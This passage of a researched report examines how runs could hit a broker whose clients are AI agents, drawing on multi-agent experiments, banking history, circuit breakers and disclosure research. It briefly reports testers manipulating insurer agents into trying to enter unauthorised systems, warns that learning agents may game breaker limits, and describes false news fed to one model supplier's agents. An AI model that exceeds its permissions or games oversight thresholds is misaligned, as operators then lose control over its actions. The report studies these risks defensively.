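Only the reserve rules for stablecoins deal directly with withdrawals by others. The US GENIUS Act of July 2025, which takes effect by January 2027, requires issuers to hold at least a dollar in cash, bank deposits, short-term government debt and similar assets for every dollar of tokens. An issuer that can sell its reserves quickly at close to full value can pay everyone who withdraws, so holders have little reason to rush.

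Bank deposits remain a weak point. A bank failure trapped part of USDC's reserves in 2023, yet the European Union's rules require issuers of tokens like USDC to keep at least 30% of the money they receive in bank deposits. The US law also forbids issuers from describing their tokens as federally insured. The reserve rules apply only to the issuer, so if the broker accepts USDC and spends it on computing capacity, the reserves behind those tokens don't protect the broker's clients.

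## Getting agents to commit to staying

A backstop needs a third party with money. The broker's clients can also protect one another by promising to stay, but something has to enforce the promise, because a client that expects a run has a strong reason to break it. Enforcement is fairly easy to arrange for software agents, since a client can move its claim on the broker into a smart contract that will not release it before an agreed date.

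### How many clients have to sign

An enforced promise also helps the clients that don't sign, because it limits how many others can leave. The table uses the broker with $300 in cash and $700 of capacity that it can resell for 70% of cost.

| Clients locked in | Most others that can leave | Stay, if they all leave | Leave too | Stay, on average | Leave, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | $0 | $79 | $81 | $97 |
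| 1 | 8 | $0 | $88 | $90 | $99 |
| 2 | 7 | $51 | $99 | $101 | $100 |
| 3 | 6 | $81 | $100 | $108 | $100 |
| 4 | 5 | $99 | $100 | $113 | $100 |
| 5 | 4 | $111 | $100 | $116 | $100 |

Once five clients have locked in, the other five are better off staying whatever the rest do. Five inattentive clients would protect the broker equally well, but an operator can verify only the locks. The last two columns treat every possible number of leavers as equally likely. On that assumption, two locks are enough, but only by about a dollar, so planning for five is safer.

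Signing first is risky because a client that locks in alone gets nothing if the other nine leave. But if five have signed and the other five leave, each signer still gets $99, so a contract that takes effect only when the fifth client signs removes nearly all of the risk. Clients are still tempted to let others sign, because a client that stays out gets the same $114 and can leave if it needs its money. That temptation disappears for a client that knows exactly four others have signed, since a run remains possible without its signature.

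The broker could pay clients to sign, but the money would come out of what everyone shares at the end of the month. If it promised $5 to each of five signers, a client that hadn't signed would still get $107 by staying while the other four non-signers left. If it promised $15 each, that client would get $99, and five signers would no longer be enough to rule out a run.

### Three kinds of commitment in FRAIL

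Fu and colleagues tested paid commitments and two unpaid kinds. The institution in the table is the bank, the borrower or the crowdfunding project's founder, depending on the situation.

| | Paid commitment | Unpaid agreement | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The institution makes offers to chosen participants | The institution asks participants to sign | Participants join a group of their own |
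| Payment | Due only if the institution succeeds | None | None |
| Exit | None before the agreed end | After one round's notice | After notice, with no way to rejoin |
| Who sees what | The institution chooses which terms and acceptances to reveal | Signers see the total committed, and the institution may show it to others | Members see one another's positions, and may vote to publish the total |

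All three bind immediately, and the software blocks any withdrawal that would break a commitment. It also certifies what agents disclose, so they can withhold information but cannot falsify it. A member's request to leave the bank's coalition starts a three-round process during which other members can add their names. Those that leave can withdraw only in the round after the process ends.

The next table shows how many episodes out of 35 succeeded.

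| | No commitments | Paid | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank survived | 8 (23%) | 19 (54%) | 25 (71%) | 26 (74%) |
| Borrower repaid everyone | 6 (17%) | 18 (51%) | 22 (63%) | 20 (57%) |
| Project launched | 27 (77%) | 34 (97%) | 30 (86%) | 30 (86%) |

In the bank run, coalitions beat agreements by only one episode, but the gap is wider on Fu and colleagues' measure of total payoffs, which runs from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Coalitions scored 0.74, agreements 0.62 and payment 0.51. In the debt rollover, agreements did best, with 0.63, possibly because the borrower could approach its creditors directly before their loans fell due, while a coalition had to wait for them to join.

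Payment never scored highest on this measure, although it led to the most project launches. Its projects launched late, in round 3.3 on average compared with round 1.3 under coalitions, and backers' money earned nothing until then.

Promised payments weaken the institution that makes them, because they count as debts as soon as a participant accepts. FRAIL's bank normally fails once depositors have withdrawn more than $8.48. If it promised 10 cents each to ten of its 15 depositors, it would fail after $3.86, and the five still free to leave could withdraw enough to cause that. The borrower can promise even less, since six accepted offers of 5 cents would leave it unable to survive one early collection in the first round. Fu and colleagues found that institutions used paid offers sparingly, so depositors committed an average of $8.9 under them, compared with $10.2 under agreements and $11.9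 in coalitions.

Coalitions didn't help every model. GPT-5.6 Terra's bank failed in all five coalition episodes, just as it had without commitments, and GPT-5.6 Sol's bank survived only one. Neither model's borrower survived any. With the other five models, the bank survived all 25 coalition episodes. No model had a bank survival rate near the 74% average, so an operator needs to know which models its clients run on.

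Even that may not be a fixed trait. In the harder version of the bank scenario, Terra's bank survived three of five episodes with coalitions and all five with either of the other mechanisms. Other models also responded to different mechanisms in different situations. DeepSeek's borrower failed every time with payment or agreements but survived four of five episodes with a coalition. Claude Sonnet 5 launched the crowdfunding project only when the founder paid.

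Every agent in a FRAIL episode runs on the same model, so these results do not show whether agents running on different models would form a coalition. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models play one another at games in which self-interest works against cooperation, such as the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round without any mechanism to encourage cooperation, the models consistently refused to cooperate. The mechanisms that worked best were mediators and contracts that made payments depend on each player's action. A mediator acts for the players who delegate to it and chooses according to how many have done so, much like the contract that waits for a fifth signature. Repeated play worked far less well when partners kept changing, so it may also be less effective in markets where agents seldom meet twice.

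Keeping the broker's clients from leaving should be easier than getting players to cooperate in those games, because a client wants to stay if the others stay, while a player in the prisoner's dilemma gains by defecting even when its partner cooperates.

### Does early commitment cause success?

Fu and colleagues argue that commitments work when they come early. When participants had committed more than 45% of the money at some point in the first three rounds, 82% of episodes succeeded, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. In their account, early signers give the other participants confidence, so fewer of those others leave.

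Commitments to stay help prevent a collapse partly through simple arithmetic, whether or not they reassure anyone. Once depositors have locked in $6.52 of the bank's $15, or about 43%, the rest can't bring it down even if they all withdraw, as long as the locks hold and the bank has promised no payments.

Models that readily sign may also be less inclined to run. DeepSeek's bank survived every episode, with or without commitments, so its early signatures may have changed nothing. The comparison also counts the baseline episodes as having no commitment, which mixes the effect of timing with the effect of having a mechanism at all. This mixing doesn't explain the whole difference, because among bank-run episodes with a mechanism, survival still rose from 58% in the group with the least early commitment to 91% in the group with the most.

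The mechanisms also changed what agents knew. Agents received ordinary news about the bank a round late, but they could see offers and certified totals before deciding in the same round. Fu and colleagues suggest a follow-up in which agents in every condition get equally timely information. Locking in randomly chosen depositors at random times would also help, so that the depositors' own caution doesn't determine who signs early.

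Some evidence suggests that the coalition reassured depositors outside it. They stated a withdrawal probability near 20% per round, while in the baseline the probability rose towards 53%. But a 20% chance of withdrawing in each of 12 rounds amounts to a 93% chance of leaving by the end, so the locks probably did more than the reassurance to keep deposits in place.

### Clearinghouses and standstills

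Nineteenth-century American banks formed coalitions of this sort through their clearinghouses. *Clearinghouses and the Origin of Central Banking in the United States* (Gorton, 1985) describes how, during a panic, the clearinghouse joined its members into something like a single firm that insured deposits. The New York clearinghouse also investigated rumours about members, sometimes at the member's own request, by sending in auditors and announcing their findings. It could expel a bank that broke the rules, and did so six times in its first six years. Its members were banks, so the closest equivalent in an agent market would be a club of brokers, whereas FRAIL's coalition consists of depositors.

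In a standstill, creditors agree to stop demanding repayment for a time. After Lehman Brothers failed, each Western European bank lending in central and eastern Europe had reason to fear that the others would pull out. Under the Vienna Initiative of 2009, 17 of these banks made a similar commitment, signing letters that promised to keep lending. The IMF (2015) recounted that, without such promises, official loans to countries like Hungary and Latvia would only have paid for private lenders to leave. A lender backing the broker has the same reason to ask the clients for commitments before lending.

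De Haas, Korniyenko and colleagues (2015), in *Taming the herd?*, studied more than 350 banks in the region. Foreign banks that took part lent more steadily than others, though all types of bank cut lending sharply. The study found no sign that banks offset their commitments by withdrawing from countries where they had signed none. That side effect is worth checking for among agents, since a client locked in at one broker could raise cash by leaving another.

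Glocker and Url (2025), in *The Vienna Initiative as a Signaling Mechanism*, explain that banks had to sign the letters, accept monitoring and strengthen their subsidiaries' capital to access €24.5 billion of support. Judging by how closely the participating banks' share prices moved together, investors' herding away from them eased after the announcements. But weaker banks were more likely to sign, so the letters could have alarmed investors if no money had come with them.

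### When information calms and when it starts a run

Locks reassure other clients only if those clients know about them. A certified statement that five clients have locked in until the 30th is enough for the rest to rule out a run before that date. But if all five locks expire on the same morning, the others have reason to leave the evening before.

A committed total that is too small to protect the bank can reassure agents more than it should. In FRAIL, a depositor played by Claude Sonnet 5 stated only a 5% chance of withdrawing because it had seen a certified total of $5.60 and no withdrawals. But about $9.40 was uncommitted, more than the $8.48 in withdrawals the bank could survive, and the signers could also leave after one round's notice.

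Publishing the number of clients who have signed could do harm if the number is very small, because it shows how many have not signed. If the broker decides whether to publish, clients may take its silence to mean that few have signed. A contract that publishes the total at a fixed hour, whatever it is, avoids that suspicion but may reveal that only one client has signed.

Publishing the broker's own condition is riskier. *Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) models a market in which investors can't tell strong banks from weak ones. Identifying the strong banks restarts lending to them, but it can also start runs on the weak ones.

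Suppose ten brokers look alike. A strong broker's capacity will be worth $840 at the end of the month, and a weak one's $500. If two are weak and nobody knows which, a client expects $107 from staying as long as the others stay, so withholding the names can keep all ten open. If the weak two were named, they would lose their clients. If five are weak, staying pays only $97 on average even if everyone stays, and clients have reason to leave all ten. Publishing the names would then save the five strong brokers. Withholding the names stops working when about 41% of the brokers are weak.

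A backstop makes disclosure safer. Each weak broker has $800 to cover $1,000 of claims. If a guarantor covered the $200 gap at each one, an auditor could publish all its findings. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues find that governments with more money to spend choose to disclose more. They can end up spending less, because disclosure sometimes makes other rescues unnecessary.

The 2009 US stress tests are their main example. Early that year, according to Liberty Street Economics (2011), a New York Fed blog, investors didn't know what some assets were worth, which banks held them or how the government would treat banks short of capital. In February the Treasury announced a test of whether the 19 largest banks could keep lending through a recession worse than expected, and the Federal Reserve published the results in May. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress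 Test*, found that investors had already largely worked out which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much. Share prices fell further at banks whose capital shortfalls were larger than expected. Although the results were bad news for some banks, the tests are widely credited with restoring confidence.

European supervisors ran their own tests in 2009 and kept the results private. They published the next round, but its scope was limited, especially on government debt. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a credible backstop, and point out that the European Central Bank's much stricter review of 2014 came after Europe had created one. The comparison fits their theory, but there are too few cases to separate the effect of the information from the effect of the backstop.

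Studies of later tests have less consistent findings. *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance* lists several that found clear market reactions to US results and one, by Neretina, Sahin and De Haan, that found no significant effect on the day of release.

Public reports have another drawback for agents. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2014) favours disclosure overall but warns that markets may overreact to public news and that traders may stop gathering information themselves. If all ten clients stopped doing their own checks and relied on one audit, a mistake in it would mislead them all at once.

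The broker could instead give each client slightly different, imprecise information, for example by letting each inspect a different part of the contract. By the earlier averaging, the clients would then stay at a resale value of 90% but not at 70%. At 70%, the broker would do better with a public commitment.

The risk of a run also depends on how precisely clients can observe one another's behaviour. *Observing Actions in Global Games* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2021) shows that there is a single outcome when each player has only a vague private view of what the others are doing, but that several outcomes, including a run, become possible again when that view is precise. Clients that can read each withdrawal on a public blockchain have a very precise view.

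An auditor could also use the strategy proposed in *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024), which is to stay silent while clients stay and release public test results only if too many start to leave. Each test should have a high chance of raising confidence a little and a small chance of lowering it a lot. If clients put the chance that the broker is strong at 60%, a suitable test might raise it to 64% nine times out of ten and lower it to 24% otherwise. A series of such tests can raise confidence until staying is best for each client whatever the others do. Clients that foresee this have no reason to start leaving, so the auditor may never have to release anything.

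In the model, participants can reconsider only at random moments and can come back after leaving. But the broker's clients might all leave before the first test finished, and capacity sold in the meantime would stay sold. The method also needs a possible condition in which a client should stay even if everyone else leaves. At a resale value of 70%, no such condition exists, because if nine clients leave, the tenth gets nothing however good the capacity is. Locks can create one. For example, with four clients locked in, a client should stay whatever the others do if the capacity will be worth $845 at the end of the month, only $5 more than the broker expects.

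## Limiting exits, halting trade and reopening

Clients choose whether to lock in their money, but a broker can also use its refund terms to limit withdrawals for everyone. Economists call this suspension, and it stops the broker's refunds to clients. A trading halt instead stops people from buying and selling an asset among themselves. Here, the asset is computing capacity, so a halt would also stop the broker's own sales.

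Halting trade without also limiting exits, or the reverse, can make things worse. If the resale market halted while refunds continued, the broker could not pay the fourth client that asked for a refund. If refunds stop while people can still trade their claims, those who want out sell instead and the price falls, as happened to USDC over the weekend when most holders could not redeem it.

### Closing after the third exit

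Suppose the broker with $300 in cash and $700 of capacity announces that it will refund the first three clients that ask, then stop refunds until the end of the month. It never has to sell capacity early, so the other seven clients share $840 and get $120 each. A client that can wait has no reason to run, even if it expects all nine others to ask. It gets $120 by staying, but an average of $114 by joining them, because it then has a three in ten chance of getting only $100.

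Diamond and Dybvig proved the same result for a bank. In Diamond's example, 25 of 100 depositors need their money early. If the bank promises to close after 25 withdrawals, the other 75 depositors wait. The bank could also set the limit anywhere up to the 56th withdrawal, because waiting would still pay more than leaving.

The promise is harmless only if the bank knows how many people will need their money. If five of the broker's clients need cash at once, it turns two away, and $120 at the end of the month may be useless to an agent that must pay a supplier tonight. Suppose each client has an independent 10% chance of needing its money early. More than three will need it in about 1% of months. That rises to 12% of months if each client's chance is 20%, and to 35% if it is 30%, even though the average number in need is then three. Needs would cluster more if they had a common cause, such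 as a price rise at a supplier all the clients use. Diamond and Dybvig show that when early needs vary unpredictably, no rule for closing can match the best possible outcome, but government deposit insurance can.

Other rules treat clients in need less harshly. The broker could collect requests until noon and split its $300 equally among the clients that asked, leaving the rest of each claim in place. If five clients asked, each would get $60 now and $48 at the end of the month, and the five that stayed would get $120 each. Or the broker could pay every request at once but charge a 30% fee from the fourth exit on, to cover its loss from selling that client's share of the capacity early. The fourth and fifth clients would get $70 each now, and the five that stayed would still get $120 each.

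### When a limit makes people leave sooner

A client that might need its money later has a reason to leave before the broker closes. Suppose two clients have left and a third expects another client to take the last refund soon. It can have $100 now. If it waits, it gets $120, but too late to use if it needs the money early. It should leave now if the chance of needing the money early is above one in six. Under the 30% fee it could still get $70 in an emergency, so it should leave now only if that chance is above 40%.

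*Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs* (Cipriani, Martin and colleagues, 2014) presents a model in which the power to restrict withdrawals causes runs that would not otherwise happen. US regulators were then giving that power to money market funds, which hold short-term debt and let investors withdraw daily. From October 2016, funds holding mainly private companies' debt could charge up to 2% on withdrawals, or stop them for up to ten business days, once assets they could turn into cash within a week fell below 30% of the total. The funds published that percentage every day.

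In March 2020, investors withdrew about 30% of the money in publicly offered prime money market funds for institutions within two weeks. No fund imposed a fee or a gate (a temporary stop on withdrawals). But Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, found that money left faster from funds whose liquid assets were closer to the 30% threshold below which they could impose either one. They conclude that the possibility of restrictions made the run worse. The run eased after the Federal Reserve announced on 18 March that it would lend against the funds' assets.

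Investors also have reason to leave a fund that is short of liquid assets even without the threat of a gate, so distance from the 30% line is an imperfect measure of the fear of gates. Investors had fled similar funds in September 2008, before the gates existed. Still, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, found the evidence strong enough to change the rules in 2023, removing the gates and the link between fees and the 30% line. Institutional funds of this type must instead charge a fee when net withdrawals on one day exceed 5% of their assets, unless the cost of meeting them is negligible. The fee reflects the cost of selling a slice of the whole portfolio, much like the broker's 30%.

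That rule removes the advantage of asking to withdraw an hour earlier, because everyone who withdraws that day pays the same fee. Investors can still gain by leaving the day before. Several managers closed or converted their institutional funds before the mandatory fee took effect in October 2024, which suggests that investors who hold a fund for ready cash dislike even a small chance of a charge.

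### Halting trade

A trading halt can help when sellers act faster than buyers can arrive. On 6 May 2010, futures on the S&P 500 share index fell more than 5% in under five minutes, after a large automated sell order reached an already unsettled market. At 2:45:28 pm, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. According to the joint report by the US securities and futures regulators, selling pressure eased and buyers returned during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

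The pause in futures trading did not cover individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, and exchanges later cancelled them. This shows that a halt in one market can leave a closely connected one exposed, but it was a single event, and the futures might have recovered without a pause.

China's experience was worse. Its breaker came into force on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day. The index hit both limits on the first day. On 7 January, it hit the first limit within 15 minutes of opening and the second about two minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening.

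Many observers blamed the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt sell before trading stops. The two limits were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt traders had a strong reason to sell quickly. In the US, by contrast, the first two limits for a market-wide halt are falls of 7% and 13%. The market hit the first limit on four days in March 2020 but never reached the second. But Chinese share prices were also falling for other reasons in January 2016, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The episode strongly suggests that limits should not be set close together, but it is weaker evidence that circuit breakers themselves cause selling.

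A five-second pause would not help the broker, because its cash would be just as low afterwards and its capacity would still sell for 70% of cost. A longer delay could help if it brought in more buyers. If a day's notice let the broker sell for 90% of cost, its clients would be above the tipping point of about 87%.

### Breakers for AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that respond in tiers. The mildest tier raises transaction costs or limits how often particular agents or parts of a market can act, and the strongest pauses all non-essential activity by agents. Possible triggers include volatility, a rapid rise in transactions between agents, and one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources. Reid and colleagues suggest watching for agents that switch marketplaces together, and requiring a delay between an agent's decision and its action so that others have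 time to respond. The three-round exit process that Fu and colleagues gave coalition members is a small version of such a delay.

Nobody has tested those proposals on a run. The closest test is a simulation of share selling in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026). It modeled AI agents that manage money for individual clients, using the daily returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022. Half the agents cut their clients' holdings when prices became more volatile, and three in ten halved those holdings after a 15% loss. Each rule protects the client, but many agents following the same rule may sell at once and push prices down, which leads to more selling.

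In Kohli's model, the agents' own trading pushed prices down by at least 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods when agents managed 5% of the market, and by at least 2.2% when they managed 15%. The model's circuit breaker slows trading. In its middle setting, it caps the agents' combined trades at 10% of a normal day's volume once they exceed 20%.

| Measure | Change in the worst price falls caused by agents | Days on which the breaker acts |
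|---|---|---|
| Ten equally popular model suppliers | No detectable change | None |
| Strong random noise in each agent's opinions | 12% larger | None |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller | None |
| Varying the rules' settings between agents | 52% smaller | None |
| Breaker that starts at 30% of volume | 27% smaller | 10% |
| Breaker that starts at 20% | 35% smaller | 15% |
| Breaker that starts at 10% | 59% smaller | 54% |
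| Slower trades, varied settings and the 20% breaker together | 63% smaller | 0.7% |

The tightest breaker acted on more than half of all days, so it was in effect a permanent speed limit. The combination did slightly better, almost never triggered the breaker, and had no measurable cost for clients. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing a tenth of the market, the agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. The combination reduced that to about 2.5 points, though with a wide margin of error.

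The best remedy depends on the rule the agents follow. When they all reacted to volatility, varying the settings cut the worst falls by 65%. When they all reacted to losses, varying the settings made no clear difference, but spreading out the trades cut the worst falls by 34%.

Using more model suppliers did not help because the agents' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, and the joint selling came from their risk rules. Nagaraj and Lee seem to reach a different conclusion because their example is an attack that reaches every agent through a shared model. They argue that only separating trading agents from that model, or blocking the harmful action itself, protects against a coordinated sale. Kohli tested a similar case by feeding false bad news to one supplier's agents. Prices fell 1.05% when that supplier served 80% of agents and 0.19% when it was one of ten equal suppliers.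 Using different models therefore limits the effect of a fault in one of them. When every agent receives the same news, giving the agents different exit rules limits their reaction.

The model has no common fund to withdraw from, and its agents follow fixed rules that ignore what others may do next, so its result may not fully apply to the broker. If all ten clients leave when computing prices fall by 10%, that fall sends them all out at once. If their limits are instead 6%, 8%, 10% and so on up to 24%, the same fall sends out only three, and the broker can pay them from cash. But if the fourth client then leaves because it sees three others go, varied limits only slow the run.

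### What official bodies recommend

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) as a consultation report. The report advises financial firms to give agents only the permissions their tasks require, and to be able to switch to another supplier or do the work by hand if an AI supplier fails. The Board also warns that shared models and data could amplify herding in a downturn, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

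The final version of the twelve practices came out on 15 October 2026. It added material on agents and kept all the practices voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). In one case study, a life insurer's testers manipulated agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. The practices are for individual firms, and none sets out how to halt a market of agents. A firm could follow all twelve and still run agents that leave a sound broker at the same time.

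*AI 동시 결제에 금융망 과부하 우려…유동성 압박 가능성* (이, 2026) reports a warning from South Korea's Financial Security Institute that many agents reacting to the same condition could pay at once, overloading payment systems and straining the supply of ready cash. The institute recommends checking each agent's identity and authority for every transaction, having people approve large or risky payments, and using a kill switch that can hold a suspicious payment or revoke the agent's authority. The same article describes an IMF proposal to put a separate check between the AI's instruction and the payment. Refund requests could pass through the same check, but checking identity would not stop a run, because clients have full authority to ask for their own money back.

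### Choosing the terms of a halt

The trigger should be the point where further payments start to hurt the clients that stay, which for the broker is when its idle cash runs out. The number of requests is a poor trigger because an agent can split a $100 withdrawal into ten small ones. A sudden rise in payments is also ambiguous, since agents may be buying something that has become cheap.

Traders can manipulate a fixed trigger. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey, warns that learning agents may trade just below a breaker's limit or exploit predictable price movements after a halt. It suggests that breakers may also need to use order flow, liquidity and signs of coordination. Anyone controlling three of the broker's client accounts could also withdraw $300 and stop everyone else's refunds at almost no cost. Sharing the cash equally among everyone who asks by noon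 makes this attack less effective.

Tomašev and colleagues would hide details of the monitoring from agents to prevent such gaming. But suspension protects the broker only if clients know about it beforehand, because a client that has never heard of the limit will run as if there were none. The broker can publish how it treats clients once a limit applies, including its promise never to sell capacity at a loss to pay refunds, and keep the signals it uses to detect attacks private.

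False alarms are likely to outnumber real ones because runs are rare. A monitor that checks the broker every hour makes 8,760 checks a year. If one check in a thousand gives a false alarm, and every alarm stops refunds, the broker will stop them by mistake about nine times a year. If real runs occur once every five years, about 98% of the stops will be mistakes. Each stop could worry clients, so a warning light or a short delay is a better first response than stopping refunds.

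Kohli's breaker needs the total trades of competing platforms, which don't want to reveal their clients' activity. Adding random noise to the total protects privacy but can trip the breaker. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, noise tripped it on an extra 23% of days, and the breaker reduced the worst falls by 24% instead of 41%. With ten million clients, the same privacy setting had no noticeable effect.

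People usually cannot decide to halt trading in time. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) quotes the consultation report's warnings that risks from agents "can materialise at great speed" and that the agents' actions may be "difficult or impossible" to reverse. Software could therefore impose a pause of a few minutes, and an outside auditor could decide whether to extend it. The operator should not make that decision alone, because a dishonest operator could stop refunds to hide a theft.

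The auditor needs to know whether the broker is solvent. If its capacity will be worth only $500, closing after the third exit leaves the other seven clients with $71 each, whereas closing at once would have given all ten clients $80 each.

A promise to stay closed can also be hard to keep. Ennis and Keister (2009), in *Bank Runs and Institutions*, show that once a run is under way, authorities may keep allowing some withdrawals because many of the people asking really need their money. If depositors expect this, running can become worthwhile again. Code that nobody can override would solve the problem, but it would also stop the broker from helping a client in an emergency.

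The scope of a halt matters most when other agents depend on the one that stops. If the broker stops refunds but keeps delivering computing time, its clients can finish their jobs. If it stops everything, it wastes about $28 of capacity a day, and clients may miss their own deadlines.

A halt can also spread a run to the next agent. In the network example, the collapse of three borrowers made a sound broker's lenders leave. Freezing those borrowers' payments would have had the same effect, because the broker could not have called in those loans either. Before halting an agent, an operator should check who is waiting for its payments and whether a lender can cover them. A payment facilitator or a shared price feed may need a standby replacement, since stopping one could halt thousands of agents that have done nothing wrong.

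### Why distrust outlasts the fault

*Modeling Trust and Liquidity Under Payment System Stress* (Amouzgar, 2026) simulates bank customers whose card payments start to fail, and shows how the hysteresis in the network models can arise day to day. Amouzgar ran payments at blu Bank, an Iranian digital bank, for six years.

Each customer in the model has two kinds of memory. One, called scar, records the customer's own failed payments. The other, called rumour, reflects warnings at shops, such as "cash only" signs, and the number of acquaintances who have stopped using their cards. Both run from 0 to 1 and fade slowly:

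scar tomorrow = ρ × scar today + γ if a payment failed

rumour tomorrow = ρ × rumour today + (1 − ρ) × current warnings

Here ρ is how much memory survives each step, and γ is the effect of one failure. The model caps scar at 1, and each memory can fade at its own rate. Customers withdraw money only if they are avoiding the card and both memories have passed a threshold.

Suppose ρ is 0.95 for both memories, γ is 0.1 and both thresholds are 0.5, all within the model's ranges. During a ten-step outage, all of one customer's payments fail, every shop displays a warning and all the customer's acquaintances avoid their cards. By the end, scar has reached 0.80 but rumour only 0.40, so the customer has not withdrawn anything. The bank then fixes the fault. If the shops leave their warnings up and the acquaintances keep avoiding their cards, rumour passes 0.5 four steps later, when scar is still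 0.65. The customer can then start withdrawing, even though payments are working again.

If the shops had removed their signs as soon as the fault was fixed, and signs and acquaintances had counted equally, rumour would never have reached the threshold. Amouzgar proves that withdrawals can peak after the worst of an outage, and they did in every simulation examined. Letting customers pay by instant transfer instead of by card reduced the peak share of customers avoiding cards by one or two percentage points. It did not reliably reduce total withdrawals, because customers who still distrusted the bank remained active and could move their money.

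The timing partly follows from the model's design, because two slow-moving memories must build up before anyone withdraws. Amouzgar did not fit the model to a real outage, and it includes neither withdrawal limits nor a bank's balance sheet. It is mainly useful for showing where to look for lingering distrust after a repair.

Among AI agents, a rating can have the same effect as human memory. Suppose a broker's score is the percentage of its last 100 jobs that succeeded, and clients won't hire any broker scoring below 95. A fault makes ten jobs in a row fail, so the score drops from 100 to 90. After the repair, the broker needs 95 successful jobs to get back to 95, because the failures are the last to leave the record. But no client will hire it, so even though its software works and its score is accurate, it can't recover until someone changes the rule or gives it trial work.

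### An order for reopening

A sound broker can be more fragile after a halt than before it. Suppose the broker closed after the third exit, and the next day an auditor confirms that its capacity is worth what the broker claimed. It now has seven clients, $700 of capacity and no cash. If it simply resumes refunds, a client that expects two others to leave can expect $99 by staying and $100 by leaving. Before the halt, leaving would have been the better choice only if at least five others left.

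Keeping refunds closed until the end of the month avoids the danger but strands clients in need for weeks. To reopen earlier, the broker needs money. The $404 credit line that would have prevented the original run is also enough here to make staying the better choice for a client that can wait, whatever the other six do. With that line arranged, the broker could restart in stages:

1. **Find and contain the cause.** Tomašev and colleagues would allow full activity to resume only after overseers have classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. They also want operators to track tasks that a halted agent has passed to others, since those may still be running.
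2. **Clear the queue.** Refund requests made during the halt reflect what clients feared then. The broker should cancel them and ask clients to apply again, or its software may pay them all in the first second.
3. **Publish the evidence.** All clients should receive the auditor's findings and proof of the credit line at the same time. Rating services and marketplaces should remove outdated warnings at this stage, because Amouzgar's model suggests that old warnings can cause withdrawals after a repair.
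4. **Restart the service with small jobs.** These let clients see that the broker can deliver and give it a way to rebuild its score. Their payments can stay in escrow, so a client risks little by trying.
5. **Reopen the resale market.** A short auction that gathers bids before setting a price is safer than letting the fastest seller set it. The broker and its lender also need that price to estimate what the remaining capacity would fetch.
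6. **Resume refunds in daily batches.** The broker could start with $100 a day, divided equally among the clients that ask, and raise the limit on dates it has already announced. Clients should be able to see that asking first brings no advantage.
7. **Remove the limits before the credit line.** Withdrawals may peak after the service has recovered, so the lender should stay committed until refunds have run without a limit for some time.
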